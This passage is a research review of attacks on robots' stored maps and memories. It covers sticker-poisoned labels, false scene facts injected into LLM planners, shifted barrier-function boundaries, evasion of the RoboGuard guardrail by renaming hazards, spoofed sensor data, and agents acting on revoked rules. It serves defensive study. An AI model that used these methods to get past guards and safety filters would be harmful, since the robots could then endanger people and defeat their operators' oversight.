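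Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013) describe the same property in OctoMap, a widely used program for mapping free and occupied space. OctoMap stores the logarithm of the odds, so it can update the map with each frame by addition. If the robot has seen a cube of space as free k times, it must see the cube as occupied at least k times before the map changes, assuming both kinds of reading carry equal weight. Hornung and colleagues note that this suits a building where nothing moves, but a robot usually has to notice changes faster.

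Their remedy is to cap the stored confidence, which they call clamping. With a cap worth three frames, the odds for "water" can never rise above 4³, or 64 to 1, however long the sticker stays up. Three clean frames then bring the odds back to even and a fourth corrects the label, which takes two daily visits at two frames per visit. The cap matters more the longer the attack lasts. A sticker left up for 30 days adds 60 poisoned frames, so without a cap the robot would need 61 clean ones, or 31 daily visits instead of two.

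The same cap also makes the attack easier. If the robot has correctly seen the solvent label in 100 frames, an attacker needs 101 poisoned frames to reverse it without the cap, which would take 51 days at two frames per daily visit. With the cap, four frames are enough, and the robot might collect them in one slow pass.

| Rule for combining sightings | Clean frames needed to correct "water" after 10 poisoned frames | Poisoned frames needed to replace "solvent" after 100 true frames |
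|---|---|---|
| The newest sighting overwrites the old one | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence accumulates without a cap | 11 | 101 |
| Evidence accumulates up to three frames' worth | 4 | 4 |
| The more confident label wins | 1 if more confident, otherwise never | 1 if more confident, otherwise never |

The last rule comes from *Active Robotic Perception for Disease Detection and Mapping in Apple Trees* (2026), which describes a robot that maps diseased apple trees. A new label that matches the stored one strengthens it slightly. If the two conflict, the robot keeps the one with higher confidence. One good look can therefore correct an early mistake. The rule could also help an attacker, because a large, clearly printed false label may well score higher than a worn genuine one, and then no number of ordinary sightings would remove it.

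Caps are still common in maps of occupied space, according to *Memory-Efficient Boundary Map for Large-Scale Occupancy Grid Mapping* (2026). The paper compares its own map with D-Map, in which a cube marked as occupied can never become free again, even after the obstacle has gone.

The steps and caps don't have to be symmetrical. In Hornung and colleagues' experiments, a reading of "occupied" adds 0.85 to the stored value, a reading of "free" subtracts 0.4, and the value stays between −2 and 3.5. A cube at the "free" limit therefore turns occupied after three contrary readings, while a cube at the "occupied" limit needs nine to turn free. A map of object labels could use the same asymmetry, so that changing a label from "water" to "solvent" takes fewer readings than changing it back. An attacker could then create false hazards more easily, which would mostly delay the warehouse's work.

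### Ten frames are not ten witnesses

This arithmetic assumes that the frames are independent, meaning that, given the drum's true contents, an error in one frame does not make an error in the next more likely. That assumption is false for a robot driving past a drum, because the same vision model processes the same label from nearly the same angle in each frame.

Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, make this point about ordinary detection errors. They expect a robot standing still in front of an unchanging scene to learn nothing new after a handful of images. Their model learns how strongly sightings from nearby positions depend on one another, and they used it to send the robot to more informative viewpoints. Detection improved in simulated and real trials with doors and printed signs.

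For the drum, discounting similar frames would limit the damage from a single pass. If ten poisoned frames count as only two, three independent clean frames reverse their effect. But the clean frames may be just as repetitive. If the map has already counted the ten poisoned frames in full, and then counts the two frames from each daily visit as one, recovery takes eleven visits instead of six.

Iranmanesh and Liu's third proposal is to store a label only after the robot has confirmed it from several angles or distances. This should block an error that appears from a single viewpoint, such as the word behind the knife. A sticker readable from all sides would still pass, because averaging over frames removes errors that vary between frames, and the sticker produces the same error in every frame.

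Heckman, Biggie and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps*, show how much repeated accidental errors can damage a map. They compared several rules for combining a vision-language model's outputs, using recorded data from street driving and indoor rooms. They scored each map by the overlap between its labels and the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Majority voting does not help much when the same model keeps making the same mistake. On the street data, it scored 0.196, against 0.173 for overwriting. Indoors, it did worse than overwriting, at 0.140 against 0.207.

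Their own method rejects any claim that contradicts a separate source of perception at that moment. If the vision-language model labels an object a pedestrian where the other source detects a car, the claim never enters the map. The method scored 0.522 on the street data, compared with 0.180 for a version that only corrected the model's overconfidence. The 0.522 relied on human-checked labels as the second source. With an off-the-shelf vision model instead, the score was 0.442.

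The method would catch a sticker that causes a chair to be labelled a "cup", if the second source recognises chairs. It would probably miss a false claim about what is inside the drum, because a source that only recognises drums provides no evidence about their contents. When the second source provides no evidence about a claim, the software accepts the claim as usual.

### False facts in the planner's own format

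Once the false label is in the map, the planner usually receives it as text. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that text is false. Their attack, *environment state-text injection* (ESTI), changes some of the facts in the scene description but leaves the user's instruction, the planner, the robot's skills and the physical scene the same.

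The attacker first chooses a goal, such as making the robot take a tomato when the user has asked for bread. ESTI then rewrites the records relevant to that goal, which may describe an object's properties, its location, what the robot can do with it, the stage of the task, or whether the last action worked. The rewritten records must keep the original format, mention only objects and actions that exist in the scene, and agree with one another. In the warehouse, the attacker might change the drum's contents to "water" and its rack from "solvents" to "cleaning supplies".

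The study assumes that the attacker has already changed the text, so its results correspond to the last factor in the earlier formula, the chance that the software uses an entry it has retrieved. They don't measure how often a false entry would be retrieved.

Liu and colleagues ran the attack in three simulated environments. ProgPrompt writes household plans as short programs, VoxPoser controls a robot arm, and AI2-THOR simulates a robot in indoor rooms. They measured planning success, meaning the plan is for the attacker's goal, and execution success, meaning that goal is met in the simulated world at the end. Each cell below gives planning success first, then execution success.

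| Planning model | ProgPrompt | VoxPoser | AI2-THOR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% / 47.06% | 97.37% / 42.11% | 100% / 48.08% | 99.12% / 45.75% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 98.18% / 63.64% | 91.38% / 41.38% | 47.62% / 34.29% | 79.06% / 46.44% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 91.11% / 44.44% | 100% / 48.39% | 100% / 50.49% | 97.04% / 47.77% |

These percentages count only the tasks that the robot completed when nobody interfered. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it completed 69.33% of tasks in AI2-THOR, 45.33% in ProgPrompt and 25.33% in VoxPoser. As a control, Liu and colleagues added harmless text of similar length and style. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on the original tasks was slightly higher with this text than without it, so the extra text alone does not explain the wrong plans.

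The attacks worked much better as false facts than as commands. When the attacker inserted the same goals into the scene description as commands, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's averages were lower, at 80.49% for planning and 34.62% for execution. The gap was largest in AI2-THOR for Qwen-3.6-Plus, which adopted the attacker's goal 5.83% of the time when it was given as a command and 100% of the time when it was given as a set of facts. A planner can learn to ignore stray commands in its input, but it has much less reason to reject a statement about where the bread is, because it needs such statements to plan.

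Liu and colleagues also tested the attack with one part removed at a time. The full attack had success rates of 100% for planning and 48.08% for execution. When they stopped matching each false claim to a suitable kind of record, the rates fell to 12.50% and 6.73%. When the altered records no longer had to agree with one another, the rates were 37.50% and 25.00%. Skipping a last-minute refresh of object names and conditions lowered the rates only slightly, to 98.08% and 44.23%.

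The 37.50% figure is mildly encouraging for robots with rich scene graphs. It suggests that one false label among many true records about the same object would mislead a planner less often than a consistent set of false ones, although the experiment did not test this. A sticker usually changes only one label, but someone with access to the map server can change the records for the drum, the rack and the room together.

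The study also included a real humanoid robot, instructed to follow a set route once and return to the start. Given a false scene description, it left the route midway and walked towards a computer. The researchers wrote the description by hand and gave it to the planner as text, so the robot's cameras played no part in the planning. The demonstration shows that false text can redirect a physical robot, but it leaves out the steps from camera to map and is a single example with no success rate.

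### Why about half of the adopted plans fail

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the planner adopted the attacker's goal almost every time, but the goal was achieved in fewer than half of the cases. Before the tests, Liu and colleagues had ruled out impossible goals by keeping only those that used existing objects and supported actions. After adopting a goal, the planner might still leave out a necessary step or include an action the robot couldn't perform. The object might be out of reach, or the robot might first need to do something else, such as open a cupboard to take out what is inside.

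None of these obstacles depends on whether the scene description is true. The simulator rejects "take the cup from the closed cupboard" because the door is shut, and it would reject the same mistake in a plan no attacker had influenced. If the attacker's plan is physically sound, nothing in this part of the system stops it. Liu and colleagues did not test any defence. They list tracking each fact's source, comparing facts across sensors and checking during execution as future work.

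The protection is also likely to shrink as robots improve. GPT-5.6-luna adopted fewer of the attacker's goals in AI2-THOR than the other two planners did, but 72% of those it adopted were achieved, compared with 48% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On ProgPrompt the figures were 65% and 47%. Liu and colleagues list plan quality among the factors that determine whether an attack succeeds physically, so a planner that writes better plans for its user may also write better ones for the attacker.

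A false label most easily causes a wrong action when the action is simple, because fewer steps can fail. To fill the floor scrubber from the mislabelled drum, the warehouse robot has to open the drum, pour or pump the liquid, and close the drum again, and it could fail at any of these steps. To stack the drum beside the heater, it only has to move and stack a drum, which it does all day. A stored label can also cause a wrong action in any later task that relies on it.

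A plan can do harm even if it fails. Execution success measures only whether the attacker's goal is true at the end, so it leaves out cases where a robot picks up the wrong object and drops it halfway. Liu and colleagues separately measured how far the robot's actions departed from its normal sequence, and they note that this measure can detect a changed target or route even when the attack doesn't reach its goal. In 33 of the 40 successful attacks in the household study, the robot carried the wrong object through the house and then failed to place it.

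## What happens when the robot remembers a dangerous area as safe?

The robot may drive into the area at full speed without its safety filter detecting a problem. The filter compares each proposed motion with a boundary, and in many designs that boundary comes from the stored map. A false safe zone can therefore produce a dangerous plan and also keep the filter from stopping it.

### The barrier condition

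Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h that the software calculates from the robot's position. It is positive in the safe area, zero on the boundary and negative in the hazard. The filter permits a motion only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that equals zero on the boundary and grows with h. The robot can move fast far from the boundary but has to slow down as it gets nearer.

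Suppose the warehouse robot is driving straight towards the loading bay, where spilled solvent covers the floor from 5 m onwards. Its range sensors detect no obstacle, so only the stored zone can stop it. Let x be the distance travelled in metres, h = 5 − x, and α(h) = h per second. Since h falls exactly as fast as the robot advances, the condition becomes

speed ≤ 5 − x

The speed limit is 0.5 m/s at 4.5 m and 0.1 m/s at 4.9 m. Even if the robot always drives at the limit, h shrinks as h(0)·e^(−t), which never reaches zero, so the robot never enters the solvent.

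Now suppose someone moves the stored boundary to 7 m. The speed limit becomes 2.5 m/s at 4.5 m and is still 2 m/s at the edge of the solvent. A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s would have started slowing at 4 m with the correct boundary. With the false boundary, it enters the solvent at full speed, starts slowing at 6 m, and stops just short of 7 m, almost 2 m into the spill. The guarantee still holds, but only for the stored boundary, so h stays positive throughout and the filter's log shows no violation.

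A more cautious α would delay the robot but would not keep it from reaching the solvent. The filter that Ravichandran and colleagues built uses α(h) = 0.25h, which would lower the false limit at 4.5 m from 2.5 to 0.625 m/s.

A safety margin helps only against small errors. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) reviews barrier functions whose guarantee covers perception errors up to a fixed bound. *GUARDIAN* (2026) extends filtering to deliberate attacks on perception, assuming the attack is weak enough. In the loading bay, a 0.3 m margin would move the false boundary from 7 m to 6.7 m. If the attacker deletes the zone, there is no boundary to add a margin to.

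### Filters that build constraints from labels

In the semantic safety filter that Brunke and colleagues published in 2024, the boundary depends on an object's label as well as its position. For the pair "laptop, above", the software takes the measured points of the laptop, extends them upwards beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape around the result to define h. Labels also determine whether the arm approaches an object more slowly, through a flatter α, and whether it must keep a cup upright. A false label can therefore remove both the forbidden space and the slower approach.

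Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm that a person steered remotely. When the arm carried a cup of water near a laptop and books, it broke a constraint in 59.40% of time steps with no filter and 41.90% with a filter that handled only physical limits such as collisions. With the full filter, it broke no constraints in this task or in any of the 40 trajectories across three scenes.

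The zero reflects how well the system enforced its constraints. Brunke and colleagues counted violations only against constraints the system itself had generated, so a missing constraint could not count as broken. The 41.90% figure roughly indicates what happens when a false label removes the semantic constraints and leaves only the physical ones.

The language model that writes the constraints seems less likely than the map to miss a hazard. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, it produced 99% of the correct ones when queried about one pair of objects at a time, though the researchers had adjusted the prompt on this kind of data until it was accurate enough. But only 60% of the constraints it produced were correct, so the filter also starts with some false restrictions that no attacker planted.

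In these tests, nothing in the scene moved unless the robot moved it. The software built each map beforehand from about 50 to 200 images. Brunke and colleagues left changing environments to future work.

Later filters are more flexible. The navigation filter of Feng and colleagues accepts new rules in ordinary language while the robot is running. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that takes the constraint as text, and it partly worked on constraints that were not used in training. Both filters still need someone to state the rule, so neither would restore a rule that an attacker had deleted.

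Two other designs use the live camera image. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses a vision-language model to adjust α according to what the camera shows. The robot kept 0.405 m further from a person than from a harmless object of the same shape. In the loading bay, however, changing α would alter the robot's speed but leave the boundary at 7 m.

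Ravichandran and colleagues go further and derive the boundary itself from what the camera shows. In simulated tasks that sent the robot towards a hazard, such as an area closed off by cones, their filter prevented the violation in 93.3% of runs. A version with rules written before the robot started prevented it in 16.6%, and a filter that only avoided collisions never did. On a real four-legged robot, their filter succeeded in 86.6% of runs.

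Even this design builds up a memory as it runs. It divides the floor into cells 0.2 m wide and counts the measured points in each cell that the vision software has marked safe or unsafe. It treats a cell as safe if at least half of its points are marked safe. Old points weigh as much as new ones, so a robot that kept this grid for months could be as slow to register a new hazard as an uncapped map is to correct the drum's label. One close view may supply many points at once, which could shorten the delay.

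### RoboGuard checks plans against a stored graph

This kind of filter corrects motions, while a guard checks the whole plan before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* describes RoboGuard, a guard for robots whose plans come from a language model. RoboGuard is mainly meant to stop *jailbreaks*, instructions worded to make the planner ignore its safety training.

The designer gives RoboGuard general rules, such as "avoid hazardous areas". A separate language model, which never receives the user's instructions, reads these rules together with the robot's scene graph. The graph is text that lists regions, objects and the links between them. The model turns the rules into formal constraints for that building, such as G(!goto(region_1)), which means "never go to region 1". Conventional software then checks each step of the robot's plan and rejects the plan if any step breaks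 a constraint.

RoboGuard works well against jailbreaks. In simulation, the strongest attack prepared in advance made the unguarded robot adopt a harmful plan in 92.3% of attempts, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. When the attacker could read the guard's rules, its constraints and the scene graph, the rate was 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, the same attack succeeded in every attempt without the guard and in none with it. Taheri and colleagues later measured somewhat higher rates on the same 70 harmful requests, with 5.71% for ordinary attacks and 10.00% for attackers who could observe the guard's decisions.

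In all of these tests the attacker could at most read the graph, not change it. The paper proves that RoboGuard always returns a safe plan, but "safe" means consistent with the constraints the language model wrote. It also acknowledges that a badly compromised graph would cause safety failures and that preventing them would require safeguards on perception.

An attacker might only need to rename a region. RoboGuard instructs the language model that some regions have meaningful names and that it should not infer much from a generic one such as "ground_1". If the attacker renamed a construction area "ground_1" and nothing else in the graph indicated a hazard, the model would probably write no constraint for it.

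### Why the planner and the guard can fail together

Two separate checks normally catch more errors than one. Suppose, with invented rates, that a planner writes an unsafe plan for 10% of jobs and a guard misses 5% of unsafe plans. If these errors are independent, only 0.5% of jobs go ahead with an unsafe plan. But they are not independent when the planner and the guard read the same false entry.

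Two warehouses could have identical scene graphs that mark the loading bay as clear, when the bay is clear in only one of them. In the other, solvent covers the floor and an attacker has changed the bay's entry in the graph. A guard that receives only the graph, the rules and the plan has the same input in both warehouses, so it must give the same answer, apart from random variation in the language model. If it correctly approves a trip through the clear bay, it also approves one through the solvent. Better reasoning can't fix this, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases.

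RoboGuard's real-robot trials include a harmless demonstration of the same dependence. A user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The graph contained no person at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. When the robot saw someone and added them to the graph, RoboGuard quickly wrote a constraint and stopped the attack. An attacker who could keep the person out of the graph would presumably also prevent RoboGuard from writing the constraint.

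Adding more checks doesn't help if they all read the same record. The guard that Taheri and colleagues built has five cooperating agents, which judge the instruction, the goal and the plan separately. It blocked every attack in their tests, including those by attackers who could watch its decisions, but all the attacks came through the instruction. The agents share one symbolic record of the world, so if it described a solvent spill as clean floor, they would all start from the same mistake.

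Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, came closest to testing a planner and a guard on a shared graph. They ran RoboGuard with SPINE, a language-model planner, on 14 simulated tasks, and the graph was correct throughout. In every layout, RoboGuard wrote the right rule, which was to keep out of a construction area. It still approved two plans that broke the rule. Each plan listed only the destination, a laboratory, and the only route there ran through the construction area. RoboGuard checked the listed actions and never saw the places in between. (Five other tasks gave no result because the two programs used different formats for one command.)

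GARV, the method Das and colleagues propose, expands each action into its full route through the graph and checks every region along it. It found both hidden violations and all 12 that the team had built into a separate test set. But its certificate applies only to the graph, and Das and colleagues warn that a stale graph or a missing link can invalidate it. If an attacker had removed the word "construction", the expanded route would have passed through a region that looked ordinary.

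None of these studies poisoned a shared graph and measured how often the planner and the guard failed together. Some false entries would mislead the planner but not the guard. If someone records the floor scrubber in the solvent store, the planner will try to send the robot there, but a guard with a correct entry for the solvent store will block the trip. The two fail together only when the guard's constraint depends on the false entry. An attacker who wants a dangerous trip approved has to falsify the entries that mark the danger, and any correct entry that remains, such as the room's name or a nearby warning sign, may still trigger a constraint.

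The best protection against shared failure is a guard with a different source of information. Such guards are not standard. According to *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026), work on semantic mapping generally treats a map as trustworthy once the robot has built it. A live camera can supply independent evidence, although a sticker that is still in place could mislead the camera as well. (A later section covers how well fresh looks work on real robots.)

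### Old memories on a frozen lake

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested language models in a toy world and found that a false memory can prevail even when the hazard is visible. The memories became stale because the world changed at random, not because anyone poisoned them.

The SpatialSTALE benchmark uses FrozenLake, a simple game on an 8 × 8 grid. About a quarter of the squares are holes and the rest are ice. The player starts in one corner and has 50 steps to reach the opposite one. Stepping into a hole ends the game, which the study counts as a death. The model receives 64 written memories, one per square, such as "SAFE at (2,5): Frozen ice, safe to walk". Before or during the game, the software turns some ice into holes and some holes into ice without updating the memories. The start, the goal and at least one safe route always remain.

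At every step, the model also receives the complete current grid, which is always correct. When a new hole opens, the prompt includes both the grid showing the hole and a memory that lists that location as safe. The model could reach the goal by ignoring its memories, so the additional deaths with memories occur because it gives old text more weight than current information.

Sun and Zhang compared four ways of handling the memories:

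- The model receives all 64 memories unchanged.
- The model checks the whole list once against the current grid and removes the entries that look wrong.
- The software audits the list in batches of ten, asking the model for a yes-or-no verdict on each entry, and removes those it judges stale. If the grid changes during the game, the audit runs again.
- The model receives no memories.

The table shows death rates when the changes happened in clusters before the game, which left 14.1% of the memories stale on average. Each figure covers 250 games on 50 maps, with the current grid given as text.

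| Model | All memories | One self-check | Batched audit | No memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 66.0% | 31.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 34.8% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

GPT-4o died more than twice as often with stale memories as with none. The games in which it died lasted 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones, which suggests that it often walked straight along a remembered route into a new hole. In one game, it followed its memories to a square that had become a hole and died on step 9. On the same map with audited memories, it went around that square and reached the goal in 26 steps.

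The effect was smaller, and sometimes absent, in the other three models, which are all newer than GPT-4o. For Qwen3.6-Plus the gap was only four percentage points. When the grid changed during the game, GLM-5.1 died slightly less often with stale memories (3.2%) than with none (4.8%). The 74.4% rate is therefore the worst case in the study and not typical of current models.

Death rates also make having no memories look better than it was. Without memories, GPT-4o reached the goal in 28.8% of games and ran out of steps in 43.2%. It reached the goal in 32.8% of games with audited memories and in only 14.4% with stale ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, having no memories was better on both counts, in all three patterns of change. This is partly because a player who can see the whole grid has little use for memories. A warehouse robot can't see the loading bay from aisle 4, so it can't simply discard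 its map.

### When the audit has to use pictures

The audit worked well when the model received the current grid as text. Sun and Zhang scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged entries that were stale with the share of stale entries that the model flagged, where 1 is perfect. Four of the six models averaged above 0.88 on text. In GPT-4o's games, replacing its verdicts with perfect ones did not detectably change how often it reached the goal, so most of its remaining failures probably came from poor route choices.

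Showing the same grids as pictures affected some models much more than others. Qwen3.6-Plus kept an F1 of 0.887, almost the same as on text. Claude Sonnet 4.6's F1 fell by 0.134, GPT-4o's fell by 0.598, and GLM-5.1's fell to 0.067. Since Qwen3.6-Plus could read the pictures, their quality doesn't explain the other models' failures.

GLM-5.1's errors would be hard to notice in use. It flagged "safe" memories as stale in 4.5% of cases where the square had become a hole and in 5.0% of cases where it was still ice, so the picture barely affected its answer. Yet it reported full confidence every time and often described the picture as agreeing with the memory. A robot that used this stated confidence to decide which entries to keep would have kept all of these mistakes.

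In a small test that showed the grid as a picture, with 30 games per condition, the audit gave no consistent benefit. Stale memories seemed to help the models that read pictures badly. When a few scattered squares had changed, GLM-5.1 never reached the goal without memories but reached it in 23.3% of games with them. A robot with poor vision may therefore do better with an old map than with none, so it is harder to advise robot owners to distrust the map.

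The study can't show how often a real robot would enter a poisoned safe zone. The grid has no sensor noise, no walls that block the view and no safety filter, and Sun and Zhang say their numbers are not field estimates. An attacker would choose a square on the route, whereas the software changed squares without regard to the player's path. On the other hand, a single poisoned entry would be a much smaller share of the memory than the study's 14.1%. The finding that applies best to real robots is that a correct view of a hazard doesn't always override a confident written memory that the place is safe.

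### False hazards that stop the robot

An attacker can also make a safe area look dangerous. This is a *denial of service*, an attack that prevents a system from working. The barrier condition enforces a false restriction as strictly as a true one. If someone moves the stored boundary from 5 m to 3 m, a robot approaching from further back slows to a halt just short of 3 m, even though the floor is safe up to 5 m.

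If the robot is already at 4.5 m when the boundary moves, h becomes −1.5 and the speed limit becomes −1.5 m/s. The condition then requires the robot to back away at 1.5 m/s or more, which could be dangerous if someone is standing behind it. Ravichandran and colleagues' guarantee assumes that a map update never reclassifies the robot's current position as unsafe, but an attacker who can draw zones could deliberately violate that assumption.

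Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, measured how a language model that drives a robot reacts to false obstacles. The robot was a small wheeled model in simulation. Its software sorts readings from a laser range sensor into eight directions, describes each as clear or close, and puts the description into the language model's standing instructions. The model then chooses to move forward, turn left or stop. Dorzhiev sent false sensor messages ten times a second and ran each pattern 30 times:

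| False readings | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Obstacle in front, all other directions clear | Turned left in 30 of 30 runs |
| Obstacles in all eight directions | Stopped in 30 of 30 runs |
| Front clear, obstacles in the other seven directions | Stopped in 30 of 30 runs |

The model stopped even though the last pattern left an open path ahead. It also responded more reliably to false readings than to commands. When Dorzhiev hid commands in the text on objects, the same model obeyed them in 61% to 99% of runs, depending on the wording. Dorzhiev's text filter for catching such commands does not inspect sensor readings.

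The robot should stop for an obstacle, so the 90 out of 90 result mainly shows that nothing checked whether the readings were plausible. The experiment used one language model, and the attacker needed access to the robot's internal messaging system. With that access, an attacker could also have sent commands directly to the wheels, but false readings leave normal-looking logs in which the robot appears to stop for a reason. Dorzhiev notes that authenticated messages would block the attack.

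RIPA falsifies live sensor data and not a stored map. Once the false messages end, new readings can replace the false ones. A false hazard in the map remains after the attacker leaves and, like the drawer wrongly marked as locked, may keep the robot from gathering evidence against it. (Whether such entries should expire is a question for a later section.)

How much a false hazard disrupts the robot depends on whether there is another route. Das and colleagues tested this unintentionally when they generated 30 simulated maps and placed a forbidden region on the shortest route in each, which is where an attacker would put a false one. Seventeen of the maps still had a route to the goal with no extra steps, and 28 had one with up to four extra steps. A single false hazard will therefore often cause only a short detour, but one in the only corridor to the loading bay would stop all deliveries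 there.

Some defences against false hazards work only on brief ones. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tests a rule that a car should brake hard only after an obstacle has persisted for a short time. This can filter out a false obstacle that flickers, but it also slows the car's reaction to a real one. The rule would not filter out a false hazard stored in a robot's memory, because stored hazards persist by design.

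Audits may also be better at removing false permissions than false restrictions. In the clustered version of the frozen-lake test, with the grid shown as a picture, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94.5% of the memories that labeled a new hole safe but only 63.6% of those that labeled new ice dangerous. Qwen3.6-Plus caught nearly all of both kinds. Missing a false restriction is safer than missing a false permission.

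A robot can be unsafe even when it is stopped. One of the harmful requests used to test RoboGuard is to block an emergency exit, and a robot that halts in the exit's doorway because of a false hazard also blocks it.

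## Why can a revoked rule still govern what the robot does?

Many memory systems keep a revoked rule next to its replacement, and the planner may receive both with no sign of which one is in force. The robot can then follow the old rule even though the site manager withdrew it and the software recorded the withdrawal. This can happen without an attacker, but someone who knew about the weakness could exploit it just by asking for the right job.

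The robot still enters Aisle 4 without a human escort, although the site manager has withdrawn permission to do so. A robot can also obey a prohibition that someone has lifted, for example by refusing to enter the loading bay a week after staff cleaned up a spill and reopened it. The harm is mostly lost work. A robot can also stop following a prohibition that is still valid. If it stacks a drum beside the heater because it no longer applies the rule "keep drums away from the heater", better handling of revoked rules will not help, because nobody revoked that rule.

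### Marking a rule invalid without deleting it

CarryOn, the robot system from Wang and colleagues, deletes a preference when the user withdraws it. Many memory systems for software agents instead use *soft revocation*, which marks an entry as invalid but keeps it in the store. This preserves the history, so after an accident in aisle 4, an investigator could look up which rule applied that day.

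Soft revocation works only if the software checks the revocation mark each time the planner reads the entry. An entry has *retrieval-time validity* if it is still in force when it is read. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that researchers have concentrated more on storing and retrieving such records than on governing them. One of its examples is a cached credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse.

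### Five memory systems and a revoked rule

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether memory systems for software agents enforce revocation. They wrote nine office scenarios, each with an old record that permits a harmful action and a current rule that forbids it. In one, the old policy let agents send personal data to outside vendors. In another, the old record is a stored command to grant access rather than a policy.

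Each trial began with both records in the store. A user asked an ordinary question, and the software returned the records most similar to the question, usually ten. A language model then read their text and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The text came without dates or validity marks, which is how applications normally pass memories to a model. Each full test had 810 trials, with nine models and ten trials per scenario.

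The researchers either wrote both rules into the store directly, with the old one marked as revoked, or gave the software ordinary text describing the change and left it to work out that the old rule no longer applied. The second method is closer to how a site manager would tell a robot about a new rule.

| Memory system | Old rule marked as revoked | Change described in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
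| Graphiti | Returned the old rule anyway | Recorded the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Mem0, default settings | Withheld the old rule | Recorded it in 0 of 9 |
| Mem0, default filter switched off | Returned the old rule anyway | Recorded it in 0 of 9 |
| LangMem | Deleted the old rule | Recorded it in 0 of 9 |
| Cognee | Deleted the old rule | Recorded it in 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Does not accept rules in this form | Recorded it in 6 of 9, but hid the mark |

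None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. They failed in three ways:

- The software never recorded the revocation. Given ordinary text, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee stored both rules as if both were current.
- The software recorded the revocation but hid it. Zep left the mark out of everything it returned, so an application could not filter by it.
- The software recorded the revocation and showed it, but did not enforce it. Graphiti did this by default, and Mem0 did it with its filter off.

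Shen and colleagues measured the consequences most fully for Graphiti and the altered Mem0, where they could confirm that the mark was in place. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). They never took it when the store returned no revoked rule.

Almost half of those 699 cases come from Mem0 with its default filter switched off, which Shen and colleagues did to compare the same data with and without the filter. Agents took the unsafe action in 341 of 810 trials with the filter off and in none with it on. This is good evidence that the filter works, but the 341 cases don't reflect what Mem0's users normally get. With Graphiti, agents took the unsafe action in 358 of 810 trials without any such change.

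Both configurations ranked the revoked rule above its replacement in every scenario. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the old rules' wording, which tended to be more absolute, a style that similarity search ranks higher. A blunt "no escort needed in aisle 4" could likewise outrank a longer replacement that lists who may act as an escort and when.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The unsafe rate ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, both of which the study classes as efficient models, and was 33.3% for GPT-5.5. A model given two contradictory, undated rules has little basis for choosing between them, however well it reasons.

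The unsafe rate depended more on the scenario than on the model. It was 81.0% in the four scenarios where the agent's standing instructions did not mention the harmful action, and 12.9% in the five where they forbade it. In the second group, 83 of the 116 unsafe actions came from a single scenario about deleting backups. Its rule was the only one with an exception, which allowed deletion with written approval. Its old text was also the only one that included a claim of priority, so it's unclear from the study which feature caused the failures. The aisle 4 rule also has an exception, which lets the robot enter with an escort.

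These two groups show that the 43.1% average depends heavily on the mix of cases, so it would be a poor estimate for any particular warehouse. Because the groups contain different scenarios, we can't use them to measure how much a standing prohibition helps.

### Filtering before the model reads

Shen and colleagues compared several defences on the same trials.

| Defence | How it works | Unsafe actions |
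|---|---|---|
| None | The model reads whatever the store returns | 43.1% |
| Instruction | The prompt tells the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output check | A check blocks the chosen action if it conflicts with current policy | 18.1% |
| Store-level filter | The store returns only records that are not marked as revoked | 0% |

The instruction did little because the model could not identify which fact had been superseded. With Gemma-3-27B, the unsafe rate rose from 38.9% to 43.3%. The output check still let through 18.1%, even though the researchers had given it the text of the revoked rules, which it would not have in normal use.

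The filter removes the conflict before the model sees it, but it needs a visible mark, and the application has to run it on every read of the store. In a related test, three agents shared one Graphiti store. One carried out a task, one reviewed which action the policy required, and one planned the next job. When the first agent acted unsafely, the reviewer independently chose the unsafe action in 341 of 354 runs (96.3%). With the filter on every read, no agent acted unsafely. This test is the closest measurement so far of the failure described in the previous section, where a planner and a guard both rely on the same false entry.

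Checking commands just before execution did not help either. In a test with simulated tools, agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. A rule that refused dangerous commands left that number at 62 because it did not classify most of the actions as dangerous. Filtering the memory reduced the number to 8. A robot's collision filter would similarly allow a slow, careful drive down aisle 4, because the drive breaks no geometric constraint.

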